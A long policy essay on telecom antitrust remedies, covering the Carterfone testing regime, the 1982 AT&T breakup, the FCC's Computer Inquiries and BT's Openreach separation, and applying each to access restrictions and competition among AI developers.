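The Carterfone dispute suggests how to test a company's claim that safety requires it to refuse access. The company should name the harm and show that it is worse than any harm its own products cause when doing the same job. A regulator can then set a measurable limit on that harm and have someone other than the company test against it. The same limit should apply to the company.

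Anthropic restricts access to its strongest publicly announced model on safety grounds. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two versions of the model that the company released in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

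The hazard is plausible, because finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. But suppose Anthropic sold a tool for finding security flaws and a startup with a competing tool applied for access to Mythos. Anthropic might refuse because the startup had poor security or because it was a competitor, and the startup could not tell which. A neutral test would let the startup find out.

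The test would first need a baseline, such as a model that anyone can download. Testers could give that model to some people with moderate hacking skills, give Mythos or Fable to others, and ask them all to break into a simulated company network. If the downloadable model helped as much as Mythos, the restriction would protect almost nobody. If Mythos helped far more, the restriction would be justified, leaving the question of who should get access.

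Part 68 did not address that question, because it registered telephone models regardless of who would own them. Mythos may be safe when a hospital's security team uses it and dangerous when a criminal does, so a tester would have to assess customers as well as the model. Published conditions might cover how an applicant protects its accounts, whether it records its requests to the model, and whether it has permission to test the systems it targets. Applicants would need a decision by a deadline, with reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic's own product teams should meet the same conditions, or the result would resemble the Atlanta hotels. An auditor could also compare how often Anthropic refused competitors with how often it refused similar applicants that did not compete with it.

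The tester could start from Anthropic's internal thresholds, much as the FCC started from the telephone companies' standards. But the test questions would have to stay secret. Unlike a telephone designed to meet a published limit, a model trained on published test questions may pass without being any safer.

The analogy fails most seriously when regulators try to list the harms to test for. A telephone could affect the network only through the plug, so the FCC could measure its effects there. The harm from a general-purpose model happens away from the point of connection, after someone acts on its answers, and users may discover abilities that nobody tested. A test could show that a model exceeds a limit for known dangers, but passing would be much weaker evidence of safety than it was for a telephone.

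The incentives also differ. Damage to the network would have hurt AT&T itself, so the main worry was that AT&T would restrict access too much. An AI developer earns money by selling access, and strangers bear most of the harm from misuse, so the developer might also restrict access too little. A neutral tester would sometimes have to tell Anthropic to tighten its rules.

The FCC also had legal authority over AT&T, because the Communications Act required telephone companies' practices to be reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. US law places no comparable general duty on AI developers, so an access test would need a new law, a decree or the developer's consent.

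A telephone company can disconnect a faulty device, but nobody can recall instructions for making a pathogen once a model has provided them. Judge Greene could also weigh AT&T's claims against decades in which customers had attached some outside equipment, apparently without substantial harm. A newly released model has no such record. It therefore makes sense to keep restrictions on dangerous capabilities in place during a dispute, even though delay would again favor the incumbent. To limit that advantage, the tester would have to decide within weeks, because a decision that took as long as Hush-A-Phone's would come too late, after several new generations of models.

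## The 1982 decree that broke up the Bell System

AT&T also had competitors in markets other than telephones. In November 1974, a year before the FCC adopted Part 68, the Justice Department sued to break up the Bell System, which provided more than 80 percent of the country's local service, long-distance service and telephone equipment. The two sides agreed to a consent decree in January 1982, near the end of a year-long trial. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, and the decree required those companies to serve every long-distance carrier equally and stay out of several other businesses. Judge Greene supervised the decree until Congress replaced it in 1996.

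### How a local monopoly could shut out competitors

The government's case rested on the wires that connect homes and offices to the local telephone exchange. A second set would have cost too much to build, so every long-distance company needed AT&T's local companies to deliver its calls. AT&T also sold long-distance service itself and made equipment through Western Electric. According to the government, this combination let AT&T harm competitors in several ways:

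- The local companies gave competing long-distance carriers worse connections. AT&T's customers dialed 10 or 11 digits to make a long-distance call, but a competitor's customers dialed 22 or 23.
- AT&T could make local customers pay for its competitive businesses. Suppose a repair crew spent half its time on long-distance lines and AT&T recorded all its wages as a local expense. Regulators would let AT&T recover the wages through local rates, and AT&T could then undercut its long-distance competitors without losing money.
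- The local companies bought from Western Electric even when other manufacturers offered better or cheaper equipment. Local rates covered the extra cost, so overpaying did not hurt profits.

AT&T answered that its long-distance competitors were skimming the cream. Because AT&T charged the same rates on busy routes as on quiet ones, a competitor could build lines only between big cities and undercut it there. Greene was not persuaded. In his August 1982 opinion on the settlement, reported as *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983), he pointed out that the FCC had clearly begun to promote competition by the mid-1970s and had never directly forbidden AT&T to charge different rates on different routes.

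AT&T's broader defense was that regulators had reviewed or approved almost everything it did. Mark Rosenblum, then AT&T's vice president for law and public policy, said in the 1995 *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* that courts had repeatedly rejected that defense. He counted more than 70 private antitrust suits against Bell companies on similar theories.

William Baxter, the Stanford law professor who ran the Antitrust Division when the case went to trial, thought regulation was part of the problem, because a regulator that limits profits on local calls gives the company a reason to seek extra profit in neighboring markets. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) recounts that Baxter resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration. Watzinger and Schnitzer call Bell's incentive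 to exclude competitors debatable, because the FCC should have been able to prevent exclusion with its own rules.

### Why Greene preferred a breakup to a list of rules

Greene compared the breakup with other remedies, such as making AT&T sell Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. That sale would not have helped competitors in long distance, where he thought the government's evidence was strongest, and it might have damaged the laboratory by cutting its ties to the businesses that used its inventions.

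Another option was an injunction, a detailed list of forbidden conduct that court-appointed officials would enforce. Greene doubted that anyone could write one. The evidence suggested that for thirty years AT&T had moved from one anticompetitive practice to the next as regulators and courts blocked each one.

Greene was even more doubtful about enforcement. Two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the commission had never been able to enforce the law against the company. They blamed the agency's structure and budget, and the difficulty of getting information out of AT&T. Greene concluded that enforcing an injunction would require a vast permanent staff, in effect a copy of the FCC bureau within the court, and he saw no reason to think it would do better.

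The breakup was meant to make most of this supervision unnecessary. A local company owned by AT&T benefited when AT&T won a customer from a competitor. An independent local company would collect a fee for connecting the call whichever carrier the customer chose, so it would have no reason to favor AT&T.

Greene had heard most of the evidence, but he never ruled that AT&T had broken the law. AT&T settled about two weeks before it was due to finish its defense, and Greene said that his comments on the evidence were not final findings.

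### What the decree required

AT&T grouped its 22 local companies into seven regional ones and gave its shareholders stock in each, so it did not have to find a buyer for them. An AT&T shareholder ended up owning parts of eight companies, AT&T and the seven regional ones.

Dividing the property was harder. Most observers agreed that at least 80 percent of the assets clearly belonged to either local or long-distance service. The rest, including buildings, cables and switches, served both. The decree also divided the Bell System's territory into areas, usually no larger than one metropolitan region. Local companies could carry calls within an area, and calls between areas went to AT&T or one of its competitors.

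The equal access rule required the local companies to give all long-distance carriers connections "equal in type, quality, and price" to those AT&T received. The decree phased this in because AT&T had designed the network around its own long-distance service and the local companies had to modify their switches. They had to begin offering equal access by September 1984, make it available for a third of customers a year later, and offer it everywhere on request by September 1986. They also could not favor AT&T when they bought equipment, set technical standards, shared technical information or planned their networks.

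Under the rule, a customer could choose any carrier as the default and reach it by dialing the usual 10 or 11 digits. Calling through a carrier other than the default or AT&T still took 14 digits, because full equality would have required renumbering the national system. Greene accepted this difference because he considered it too small to justify the cost of renumbering.

The line-of-business restrictions barred the local companies from long distance, information services and the manufacture of telephone equipment. Information services were data services sent over telephone lines, including electronic news. The reasoning was slightly different for each:

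- A local company that sold long-distance service would again have a reason to give competing carriers worse connections, and the network was complex enough to hide this.
- The same danger applied to information services. Greene added that a local company with no services of its own would want to design its network for as many outside providers as possible, since each one would pay for access.
- A local company that made equipment could overpay itself and pass on the cost, or tell its own engineers about network changes before it told competitors.

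The new decree canceled the 1956 ban on AT&T entering businesses outside regulated communications. The company could now sell computers and enter any other market except one that Greene later excluded.

The decree also required the local telephone companies to set up a central organization that the government could contact in a military or national emergency. This addressed a concern of the Defense Department, which had opposed the breakup because it preferred to deal with a single telephone company. An antitrust decree can evidently impose a security duty when the remedy would otherwise create a security problem. If a court ever split up an AI developer, it could require the resulting companies to keep sharing reports of attacks on their models.

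### What Greene changed

AT&T and the Justice Department tried to avoid Greene's review. They filed the settlement with a court in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree and asked Greene only to dismiss his case. They argued that the Tunney Act therefore did not apply. Greene called the reasoning disingenuous, had the New Jersey case transferred to him and applied the act's procedures, which drew more than 600 comments. He then said he would approve the settlement only if the parties accepted his changes, and they did.

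| The settlement as filed | Greene's change | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local companies could not sell or lease telephones | They could sell them but not make them | They would be AT&T's strongest competitors in retail sales |
| AT&T took over the Yellow Pages | Local companies kept them | Advertising profits held down local rates, and California expected a $2 monthly increase without them |
| AT&T could enter any market | AT&T could not enter electronic publishing for about seven years | AT&T could delay competitors' news on its own lines and come to dominate the supply of information |
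| Competitors paid as much as AT&T for access, even while their connections were worse | Charges had to reflect the cost of each connection | Competitors could not win customers while paying full price for worse service |
| AT&T proposed to divide shared property by "reasonable" criteria | Property went to whichever company used it most | A vague test would have let AT&T keep the best assets |
| Only the parties could ask the court to enforce the decree | The court could act on its own and had to approve the reorganization plan | Past dealings between AT&T and the government did not inspire confidence |

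Judge Pitts thought he could not improve the HPE settlement in 2026, but Greene was in a stronger position. He had already heard well over 90 percent of the evidence, so he could judge the bargain. He also had leverage, because both sides had good reasons not to resume a case that had taken more than seven years. A judge who sees a settlement before any trial knows much less and has less leverage.

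Greene gave competitors a limited role in enforcement. A carrier that believed a local company was breaking the decree had to complain to the Justice Department first. The carrier could go to the court only with a sworn statement of facts showing that the department had refused in bad faith to act. This rule protected the court from a large number of complaints, but it left competitors dependent on the department's interest in the case.

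### Twelve years of supervision

The restrictions on the local companies had no expiry date. Greene expected their monopoly to weaken as technology changed, so he had the parties add a test to the decree for lifting the bans. A company could enter a forbidden market if it proved there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly power to impede competition there. It had to make this case separately for each market, and competitors could argue against it.

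Waiver requests arrived quickly, and in one early ruling Greene dealt with thirteen petitions at once. Even a technicality could lead to a lengthy dispute, as it did when AT&T agreed to buy McCaw Cellular, a mobile telephone company. The decree barred AT&T from acquiring stock or assets of the local Bell companies, and McCaw owned minority shares in some cellular systems that Bell companies controlled, which counted as Bell companies themselves. AT&T asked for an expedited ruling, and in April 1994 Greene turned it down for the time being, as he recounted in *United States v. Western Electric Co* (1994). He granted a limited waiver later that year after fuller briefing, observing that the decree had never been intended to keep AT&T out of cellular service.

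The regional Bell companies had a similar problem. Their cellular customers drove across boundaries that the decree had drawn for wired telephones, and a call across a boundary was legally a long-distance call. In 1995, eleven years after the breakup, the companies asked permission to carry such calls, and Judge Greene granted it with conditions (Greene, 1995, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*).

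The Justice Department had promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still necessary. In its first report, in 1987, it recommended lifting most of them. According to Greene, the motions that followed, taken together, sought to remove them all. Greene kept the bans on long distance and manufacturing but loosened the ban on information services so that the Bell companies could transmit other companies' services. In 1988 he also let them offer voice mail.

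The Bell companies appealed, and in 1990 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the bans on long distance and manufacturing. But it held that Greene had been too strict about information services, because neither the Justice Department nor AT&T objected to lifting that ban. When the parties to a decree agree on a change, a judge should defer to them unless the change is clearly against the public interest. Greene lifted the ban in 1991 but made clear he thought this was a mistake. The appeals court upheld the result in 1993, in an opinion by Judge Williams.

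The department negotiated the bans in 1982 and turned against most of them five years later. According to Judge Silberman, it also joined all seven Bell companies in appealing Greene's refusal to let them centralize the signals that set up long-distance calls. By then the main defenders of the restrictions were Greene and the Bell companies' competitors. A decree that lasts more than a few years will still be in force after the officials who negotiated it have left, and their successors may not want to enforce it. A judge can partly make up for this, but the 1990 ruling limited how much.

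Congress also disliked leaving so much telephone policy to one judge. The House report *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1992) describes a bill that would have written into law the conditions for entry and made the Bell companies wait five years before applying to offer long-distance service. The bill did not pass. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended the decree and let the Bell companies apply to the FCC instead of the court.

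### What happened to equipment, prices and invention

The equipment market changed fastest. Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Lawrence points out that the breakup turned one buyer into several, so a manufacturer that could not sell to one regional company could try another.

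The industry also became more productive, but Olley and Pakes (1992), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the average plant's productivity grew no faster after deregulation. The gains came mostly from unproductive plants shrinking or closing while productive ones expanded. This was hard on workers, and AT&T cut nearly 150,000 union jobs in the years after the breakup.

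AT&T conceded that it still had about 77 percent of long-distance revenue in 1981. By October 1995 the FCC had concluded that AT&T no longer had market power, partly because its share had fallen so far. Rosenblum reports that long-distance prices, adjusted for inflation, fell 66 percent in the decade after the breakup, and that customers switched carriers 27 million times in 1994 alone. He called the decree one of the most successful remedies in antitrust history.

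AT&T had a motive for this praise. In 1995 the Bell companies were lobbying to enter long distance, and the decree was keeping them out. Competition also caused only part of the fall in prices. During those years the FCC moved part of the cost of local lines from long-distance charges to a flat monthly fee, which would have made long-distance calls cheaper even without new competitors.

The best evidence on invention comes from Watzinger and Schnitzer. They counted a Patent Office technical category as affected by the breakup if Bell had received at least five patents in it during the ten years before the lawsuit, and compared these categories with others in the same branch of technology where Bell had done little or nothing. Patenting in the two groups moved together through the 1970s and began to diverge after the parties announced the settlement in 1982.

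From 1982 to 1990, U.S. inventors filed about 19 percent more patents in the affected categories than the comparison predicted, or roughly 1,065 extra patents a year. The margin of error is wide, from 7 to 31 percent. Companies that already held patents, mostly in closely related technology, accounted for about 63 percent of the increase. Competitors with the necessary skills apparently already existed but had lacked customers.

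Many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories. To test this, the economists estimated how many patents an intact Bell System would have filed, using a weighted blend of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's record before the settlement. Bell's successors filed about 24 percent fewer patents than this blend, but they filed more highly cited patents, about 16 extra a year compared with a previous average of 42.5. The economists suggest that a monopoly has less reason to pursue inventions that might replace its own products. A Bell engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret for fear that customers would make fewer calls if they might be recorded.

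At about the same time, new FCC rules on data services took effect (1980), software became easier to patent (1981), and a new appeals court for patent cases opened (1982). The economists removed software and data patents from their sample and still found an increase of about 16 percent. They also found that research spending by telecommunications companies outside the Bell System rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent, so companies were not simply filing more patents for the same amount of research.

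In the study of the 1956 decree, on which Watzinger and Schnitzer also worked, free patents produced no increase in telecommunications invention while Western Electric still had captive customers. Invention rose once the 1982 decree let the local companies buy elsewhere. But Part 68 was already in force by then, and the decree combined a breakup, equal access, entry bans and new freedom for AT&T, so the results don't show how much each part contributed.

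### Whether equal access would have been enough

Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, quotes Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston's argument that equal access alone lowered long-distance prices, and that the FCC could have ordered it without an antitrust case. Canada's regulator ordered equal access in 1993 without breaking up Bell Canada, and long-distance competition then grew faster there than it had in the United States. Stapp adds that replacing one national monopoly with seven regional ones gave local customers no new choices.

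The Canadian comparison is the strongest evidence against the breakup, and it shows that separation is not always necessary. But Canada acted nine years after the American companies separated, when the equipment and methods for equal access already existed. In the United States, the FCC did not order equal access when it was most needed. Crandall and Winston themselves say that in 1974 the agency was trying to keep MCI, AT&T's main long-distance challenger, out of ordinary calls.

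Kramer (2022) writes in *A Lesson from the Landmark AT&T Breakup*, published by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, that the FCC later changed course, partly because an appeals court made it, but that the local companies still gave competitors inferior connections. An equal access rule seems to need either a regulator strong enough to enforce it or a company with no reason to break it. Canada may have had a regulator that strong, but the testimony before Greene suggests that the United States did not.

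In *The AT&T consent decree*, the law professor Epstein argues more generally that the more ambitious a decree is, the worse it tends to turn out, and he offers the AT&T breakup as the most vivid example. He thinks telephone networks cannot become ordinary competitive markets, and that the realistic choice is between kinds of regulation. He considers the best kind to be one that only requires networks to connect with one another.

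The entry bans are the best support for Epstein's argument. They kept seven large, experienced companies out of markets where they might have competed, and they required a judge to decide which new services were forbidden. Inventors filed for a patent on a voice mail system in 1979, but the Bell companies could not sell the service until 1988. The bans still had a purpose, because a local company that entered long distance while it had its monopoly would have regained AT&T's old incentive to cheat. Removing them all at once would have risked undoing the breakup. But deciding on each new service separately was probably the most harmful way to keep them, because every delay also helped whichever competitors opposed the request.

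Epstein's evidence is weaker on the breakup itself. The local companies' purchasing changed within two years, and no judge had to decide what counted as a fair purchase. The change in ownership was the decree's most ambitious part, yet it needed the least supervision afterward.

Stapp also notes that the Bell companies later recombined. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, SBC, formerly Southwestern Bell, agreed to buy AT&T in January 2005, and Verizon agreed to buy MCI two weeks later. This may mean that the breakup separated businesses that naturally belong together, or that the separation had served its purpose, since cable and wireless companies had by then built other routes to customers. Greene had expected the case for restrictions to weaken as the local monopoly faded.

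Kramer attributes the decree's success to the FCC's earlier work. The FCC began allowing private long-distance networks around 1960 and spent roughly the next two decades working out how competitors' calls, equipment and data services should connect to the local network. The decree borrowed most of this work. Its equal access rule matched the test the FCC was moving toward, and its ban on information services relied on definitions the FCC had taken 14 years to develop. Glen Robinson, another legal scholar, likewise argued that the industry's transformation began long before the decree and did not depend on it.

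This is consistent with Greene's low opinion of the FCC, which had learned how to write workable rules but could not make AT&T follow them. The breakup removed much of AT&T's reason to resist, and the rules were ready to use.

### Splitting an AI developer

Suppose a court found that one developer had a dominant model and gave its own coding assistant better service than it gave competing assistants through its API. Under Greene's approach, the court would move the assistant into a new company and give the developer's shareholders stock in it. The developer would then earn API fees from every assistant and have no obvious reason to favor one.

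An AI developer's property would be much harder to divide. Greene could assign a telephone building to whichever company used it most, but a developer's chatbot, coding assistant and API may all run on the same model, and records of how programmers use the assistant can help train the next model. The new assistant company would need a contract for access to the model, and the court would have to supervise that contract, at least for a while.

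The theory of the case would also be weaker against an AI developer. Competing long-distance companies had no other way to reach a customer's home, but the maker of an assistant can usually switch to another developer's model. Baxter's argument about regulation doesn't apply either, because nobody limits what a developer can charge for its API. A developer with a dominant model could raise that price instead of sabotaging its customers. It might still want to sabotage them if it feared that a popular assistant would later move its users to a competitor's model, but a government would need evidence of that motive.

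Any ban on entering other markets would become outdated. The boundary between local and long-distance calls made sense in 1982 but fit mobile telephones poorly within about ten years. The boundary between a model and an application could stop making sense much sooner. Greene's time limit on AT&T's electronic publishing ban is a better template than the open-ended bans on the local companies, because it put the burden on whoever wanted the ban to continue.

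The equal access rule is easier to copy, though an AI version would need its own measures to replace the number of dialing digits, such as a maximum gap in speed between the developer's products and its competitors'. But no American agency has spent decades working out such measures for AI models, as the FCC had for telephones. Without a regulator, the court would have to develop them itself, relying mostly on information from the developer. Kramer argues that governments should pursue antitrust cases and regulation at the same time and not let the lack of one delay the other.

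## Separate divisions instead of a breakup: the FCC's Computer Inquiries and BT's Openreach

Regulators have also tried to get the benefits of a breakup without a forced sale. Under structural separation, a company keeps an activity but runs it through a separate unit with its own staff, accounts or legal form. The FCC imposed this on telephone companies that wanted to sell data services, and Britain's regulator later obtained it for the local lines of BT, the former state telephone company. In both countries, shareholders could still profit if the company favored its own services over rivals', so separation had to make favoritism harder and easier to detect.

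### The telephone company as supplier and competitor

In the 1960s, companies began selling time on large computers that customers reached over telephone lines. Stockbrokers used these services to look up prices, and hotels used them to process reservations. The telephone companies also had large computers, partly idle outside busy hours, and wanted to sell the spare capacity. In *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (2003), Cannon points out that this put them in competition with companies that depended on their lines.

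The FCC chose not to regulate data services, but it feared that telephone companies would use their local monopolies to take over the new market. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990) describes the same two dangers that the Justice Department later alleged in long distance. The companies could give competitors worse connections, and they could hide the costs of a competitive business in local phone bills. The FCC tried three approaches in proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

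### Computer I and Computer II

In Computer I, which ran from 1966 to 1971, the FCC continued to regulate communications but left data processing unregulated. It classified mixed services case by case, according to their primary use. A telephone company with annual revenue above $1 million could sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own equipment, directors and officers.

The Computer I rules were a weak test of separation because they did not apply to the Bell System, which the 1956 decree already kept out of data processing. GTE, another large telephone company, had separated its data business in 1967 and went to court only after the FCC added stricter terms, such as limits on the subsidiary's use of the GTE name. In *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (2016), Blevins finds that the FCC applied the rules in only two cases, both involving companies it already regulated.

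The primary-use test also became unworkable. By the mid-1970s a terminal on an office desk could process data as well as transmit it, and the FCC could no longer tell which function was primary. In its 1980 Computer II decision, the FCC adopted a simpler test. It regulated only basic services, which just transmitted information, and left enhanced services, which did anything more, unregulated. Carrying a telephone call was basic, for example, while recording a message and playing it back later was enhanced.

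The FCC attached two safeguards to this distinction. Telephone companies that owned lines and sold enhanced services had to sell the transmission separately, on the same published terms, to every enhanced service provider. AT&T also had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary. The FCC first imposed the subsidiary requirement on GTE as well but then exempted the company. The D.C. Circuit upheld the whole scheme in 1982 in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission*.

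When AT&T gave up its local companies, the FCC extended the subsidiary rule to the seven regional companies that inherited them. It explained why accounting rules would not be an adequate substitute. If an employee offered a household telephone service and voice mail in the same call, nobody could say with confidence how much of that employee's salary belonged to the telephone business. Separate staff, books and premises removed the need to divide such costs.

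Separation also made it easier to notice when competitors got worse connections. A subsidiary had to keep its equipment outside the telephone exchange and buy the same lines as its competitors, so they could compare their lines with the subsidiary's.

Separation led to duplication and sometimes kept a product off the market. AT&T developed a voice message system in the early 1980s and asked the FCC for permission to sell it through its local companies. The FCC refused, and later said that the public had never received a substantial equivalent. The Ninth Circuit accepted this as a real drawback of separation but noted that it was the only concrete example in the record.

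### Computer III and the courts

In August 1985, only 14 months after it had finished defending separation for the regional companies, the FCC announced that it intended to drop the requirement. Its Computer III decision of 1986 let the companies combine their telephone and data businesses if they followed several rules:

- **Accounting.** They had to divide shared costs by methods the FCC approved.
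- **Comparably efficient interconnection.** They had to give competitors connections equal to those their own data services used.
- **Open network architecture.** They had to divide the network into parts that competitors could buy separately and combine as they liked.
- **Disclosure.** They had to give notice of network changes and share information about how customers used the network.

The two connection rules protected different competitors. If a regional company's voice mail used a signal that told customers a message was waiting, the comparable interconnection rule gave competing voice mail companies access to that signal. A company with an idea the regional company had never thought of might need a different part of the network, and only the open architecture rule helped it.

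The Ninth Circuit rejected the change in 1990. It accepted that companies as large as IBM could now check the quality of their own connections, which made discrimination harder to hide, but it found no evidence that shifting costs had become harder. The FCC argued that the data market was now very competitive, and the court replied that this gave the regional companies more reason to subsidize their data services. The FCC also argued that customers could bypass the local network. The record showed that banks and large manufacturers could do so, but that households, who would pay the shifted costs, could not.

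The FCC then adopted price caps. Under a cap, rates depended on outside factors such as inflation, so a company could no longer raise them by recording data costs as telephone costs. The FCC added independent audits and detailed reporting, and planned to compare the seven companies with one another.

This satisfied the court on cost-shifting, but the FCC lost again on access. The open architecture plans it approved did not divide up the network, because doing so had proved too expensive. In *The People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the Ninth Circuit faulted the agency for dropping the separation requirement even though it had earlier treated a divided network as the main safeguard that would replace separation.

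The court also had an example of a regional company, BellSouth, favoring its own service. Georgia's utility regulator had investigated MemoryCall, a voice mail service that BellSouth was selling on a trial basis. It found that BellSouth would not let competitors put equipment in its exchanges and had delayed opening network features that competitors needed until its own service was ready. Delay of this kind is hard to write a rule against, because BellSouth did not obviously break a promise of equal connections by choosing when to develop a feature.

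The revised rules also let a regional company's data sales staff see the calling records of any customer with 20 lines or fewer unless the customer objected, while competitors needed the customer's permission first. The court upheld this difference because the FCC thought that small customers would rarely bother to give permission and that a mass market might never develop without the records.

The two defeats had little practical effect. The FCC granted waivers after the 1990 ruling, and the regional companies went on selling combined services.

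### How much the rules helped the internet

Cannon calls the Computer Inquiries a necessary precondition for the internet's success, and many legal scholars agree, though they disagree about which part of the policy was responsible. In an FCC working paper, Oxman (1999) praised the decision to leave data services unregulated. Others credit the regulation of the phone lines that carried them, which kept telephone companies from squeezing out the data companies.

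Blevins thinks both camps exaggerate. Data services grew quickly in the 1970s, and when the FCC decided Computer II in 1980, it already described thousands of unregulated vendors. He gives more credit to less famous decisions. Carterfone and Part 68 let customers attach their own modems. The FCC allowed new companies to build private lines, and AT&T responded to the threat by planning a digital network. In 1976 the FCC forced carriers to let customers share and resell leased lines, so a small company could rent a line from AT&T, add data processing and divide the cost among many users. He argues that the first Computer Inquiry helped mainly by collecting thousands of pages of complaints about the telephone network, which the FCC used in these other decisions.

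The dates support Blevins's argument for the 1970s. They support it less for the 1990s, because the internet providers of that decade grew after Computer II had given them a right to buy transmission on published terms. Separate subsidiaries can hardly explain that growth, since the regional companies were by then operating under waivers of the separation requirement. If the Computer Inquiries helped early internet providers, the duty to sell lines to everyone probably helped more than the requirement for separate subsidiaries.

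From 2002 the FCC classified broadband as a single information service, which took it outside the old scheme. The Free State Foundation (2009), arguing against reviving the rules, said that broadband providers no longer had the dominance that had worried the FCC. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, concludes more broadly that rules built around fixed technical categories rarely survive rapid innovation. Computer I is a good example. The Computer II line lasted much longer, probably because the FCC defined the regulated part narrowly and did not try to classify everything else.

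### BT's undertakings

Britain came to separation through competition law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began reviewing the industry in April 2004. Cable networks reached about half of British households, and elsewhere BT largely decided how quickly broadband arrived and what it could do. Ofcom's *Final statements on the Strategic Review of Telecommunications* (2005) concluded that competitors could not sustainably duplicate some parts of BT's network and would have to use those parts on the same terms as BT did.

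Ofcom could have referred the market to the Competition Commission, which had the power to order BT to sell its network. BT offered to reorganize itself instead. After months of negotiation, Ofcom accepted binding undertakings from BT on September 22, 2005, and did not refer the market. The agreement resembled a consent decree, but no judge had to approve it. Under British law, companies could also sue BT for damages if they lost money because it breached the undertakings, whereas competitors usually cannot enforce a US government decree.

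BT had to create a new division, which it named Openreach, to run the local lines. Openreach employed the engineers who installed and repaired the wires, and it controlled the copper, fiber and underground ducts. Other parts of BT kept the electronics that sent signals down the wires. The text that Ofcom (2014) published, with all amendments to that date, shows how BT tried to make the division behave independently:

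- Openreach's chief executive reported only to BT's group chief executive and did not sit on the committee that ran BT's operations.
- Its senior managers had six months to move into secured offices and eighteen months to move to a separate location.
- Staff bonuses depended on Openreach's own objectives, and BT could not pay them in BT shares.
- Other BT employees could not influence Openreach's commercial decisions, or see its commercial information, except in ways that were open to competitors.

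BT's board still approved the annual budget. Within it, Openreach's chief executive could authorize up to £75 million of capital spending.

### Equivalence of inputs

The most important promise was equivalence of inputs. BT had to supply a product to competitors and to its own divisions at the same price, on the same timescale, and through the same systems and processes. The undertakings define "the same" as "exactly the same", apart from trivial differences, listed exceptions such as credit checks and security, and anything else Ofcom agreed to.

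When a household ordered broadband from BT's retail division, the division had to order the line from Openreach with the same software that competitors used and wait in the same queue. This requirement was stricter than the FCC's comparable interconnection, which required connections of equal quality but let the regional company reach its own network by a different route. It was also easier to enforce, because BT lost sales of its own when the shared ordering system failed.

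The promise covered existing products as well as new ones, which made it expensive. BT's divisions had always shared their computer systems, and Ofcom's *BT OSS Separation* (2007) describes physically separating those systems as a key part of equal access. BT had to move half of the relevant customer records to physically separate systems by November 2008. The later targets, 80 percent by June 2010 and 90 percent by the end of 2012, used a looser standard in which each side had its own data and its own copy of the software. The work was still unfinished in June 2014, by which time BT and Ofcom had amended the undertakings 24 times.

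An Equality of Access Board, a BT committee with three of its five members from outside the company, checked compliance. It could commission audits, and it reviewed the list of BT employees whose jobs gave them access to information from both Openreach and the rest of BT. When the undertakings took effect, Ofcom's chief executive, Stephen Carter, said that the board and Openreach's managers had to deliver and "be seen to deliver" (ISPreview).

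### Lines, breaches and investment

After the separation, competitors quickly began renting many more of BT's copper lines and connecting them to their own equipment in BT's exchanges. Britain had fewer than 250,000 of these "unbundled" lines at the end of 2005 and more than five million by 2009. Separation was only part of the reason, since BT had recently cut the rent under pressure from Ofcom and demand for broadband was rising fast anyway.

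Service quality was harder to improve. In 2005 the chief executive of Cable & Wireless, a BT competitor, complained that one customer in four did not get a working service on the agreed date, according to Comms Business' *Cable & Wireless reacts to BT undertakings to Ofcom*. Equivalence of inputs could not fix this by itself, because BT could comply while serving everyone equally badly.

In BT's largest breach, Openreach wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for delays in delivering high-speed business lines. Ofcom fined BT £42 million in March 2017, and Openreach agreed to pay the companies about £300 million. The rule BT broke was separate from the undertakings, but the case exposed a weakness in them. Compensation that Openreach owes to another BT division stays inside BT, so BT loses money only when Openreach compensates a competitor.

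By then competitors such as Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone were arguing that BT should have to sell Openreach. They said BT spent too little on the network and planned it around its own retail business. BT answered that its size and finances made large investments possible. Ofcom accepted part of the critics' case but preferred legal separation within BT, which it thought would bring the "greatest improvements for everyone in the shortest amount of time", according to Sharecast's *BT must legally separate Openreach, Ofcom rules*.

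In March 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a distinct company with its own staff, board and strategy. BT's commitments to Ofcom (BT, 2017) let Openreach's board approve its major plans, though BT kept control of the overall budget. Openreach could also discuss joint investments with customers in confidence, and BT's group chief executive and finance chief would learn of them only in defined circumstances. In return, Ofcom released BT from the 2005 undertakings (*Delivering a more independent Openreach*, 2017). Because Ofcom had exchanged binding undertakings for commitments it described as voluntary, its power to reopen the question became more important.

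Full-fiber broadband now reaches nearly eight in ten British homes and offices, according to SeenIt's *Ofcom updates Openreach's full fibre network obligations*. Ofcom credits rules from 2021 that encouraged companies to build competing networks. That fits Nuechterlein and Shelanski's account of the United States, where lasting competition came from companies with their own networks. But unbundled lines had brought competition to millions of British homes years before the competing fiber networks arrived.

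### Two different walls

| | What the regulator separated | Who watched | What still crossed the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer II | The data business | FCC and competitors | Little, by design |
| Computer III | Only the accounts | FCC, outside auditors and large competitors | Small customers' calling records |
| Openreach, 2005 | The local lines | A board inside BT, auditors and Ofcom | Records on shared computer systems, and whatever listed employees could see |
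| Openreach, from 2017 | The local lines, in a separate company | Openreach's board and Ofcom | The overall budget and some confidential plans |

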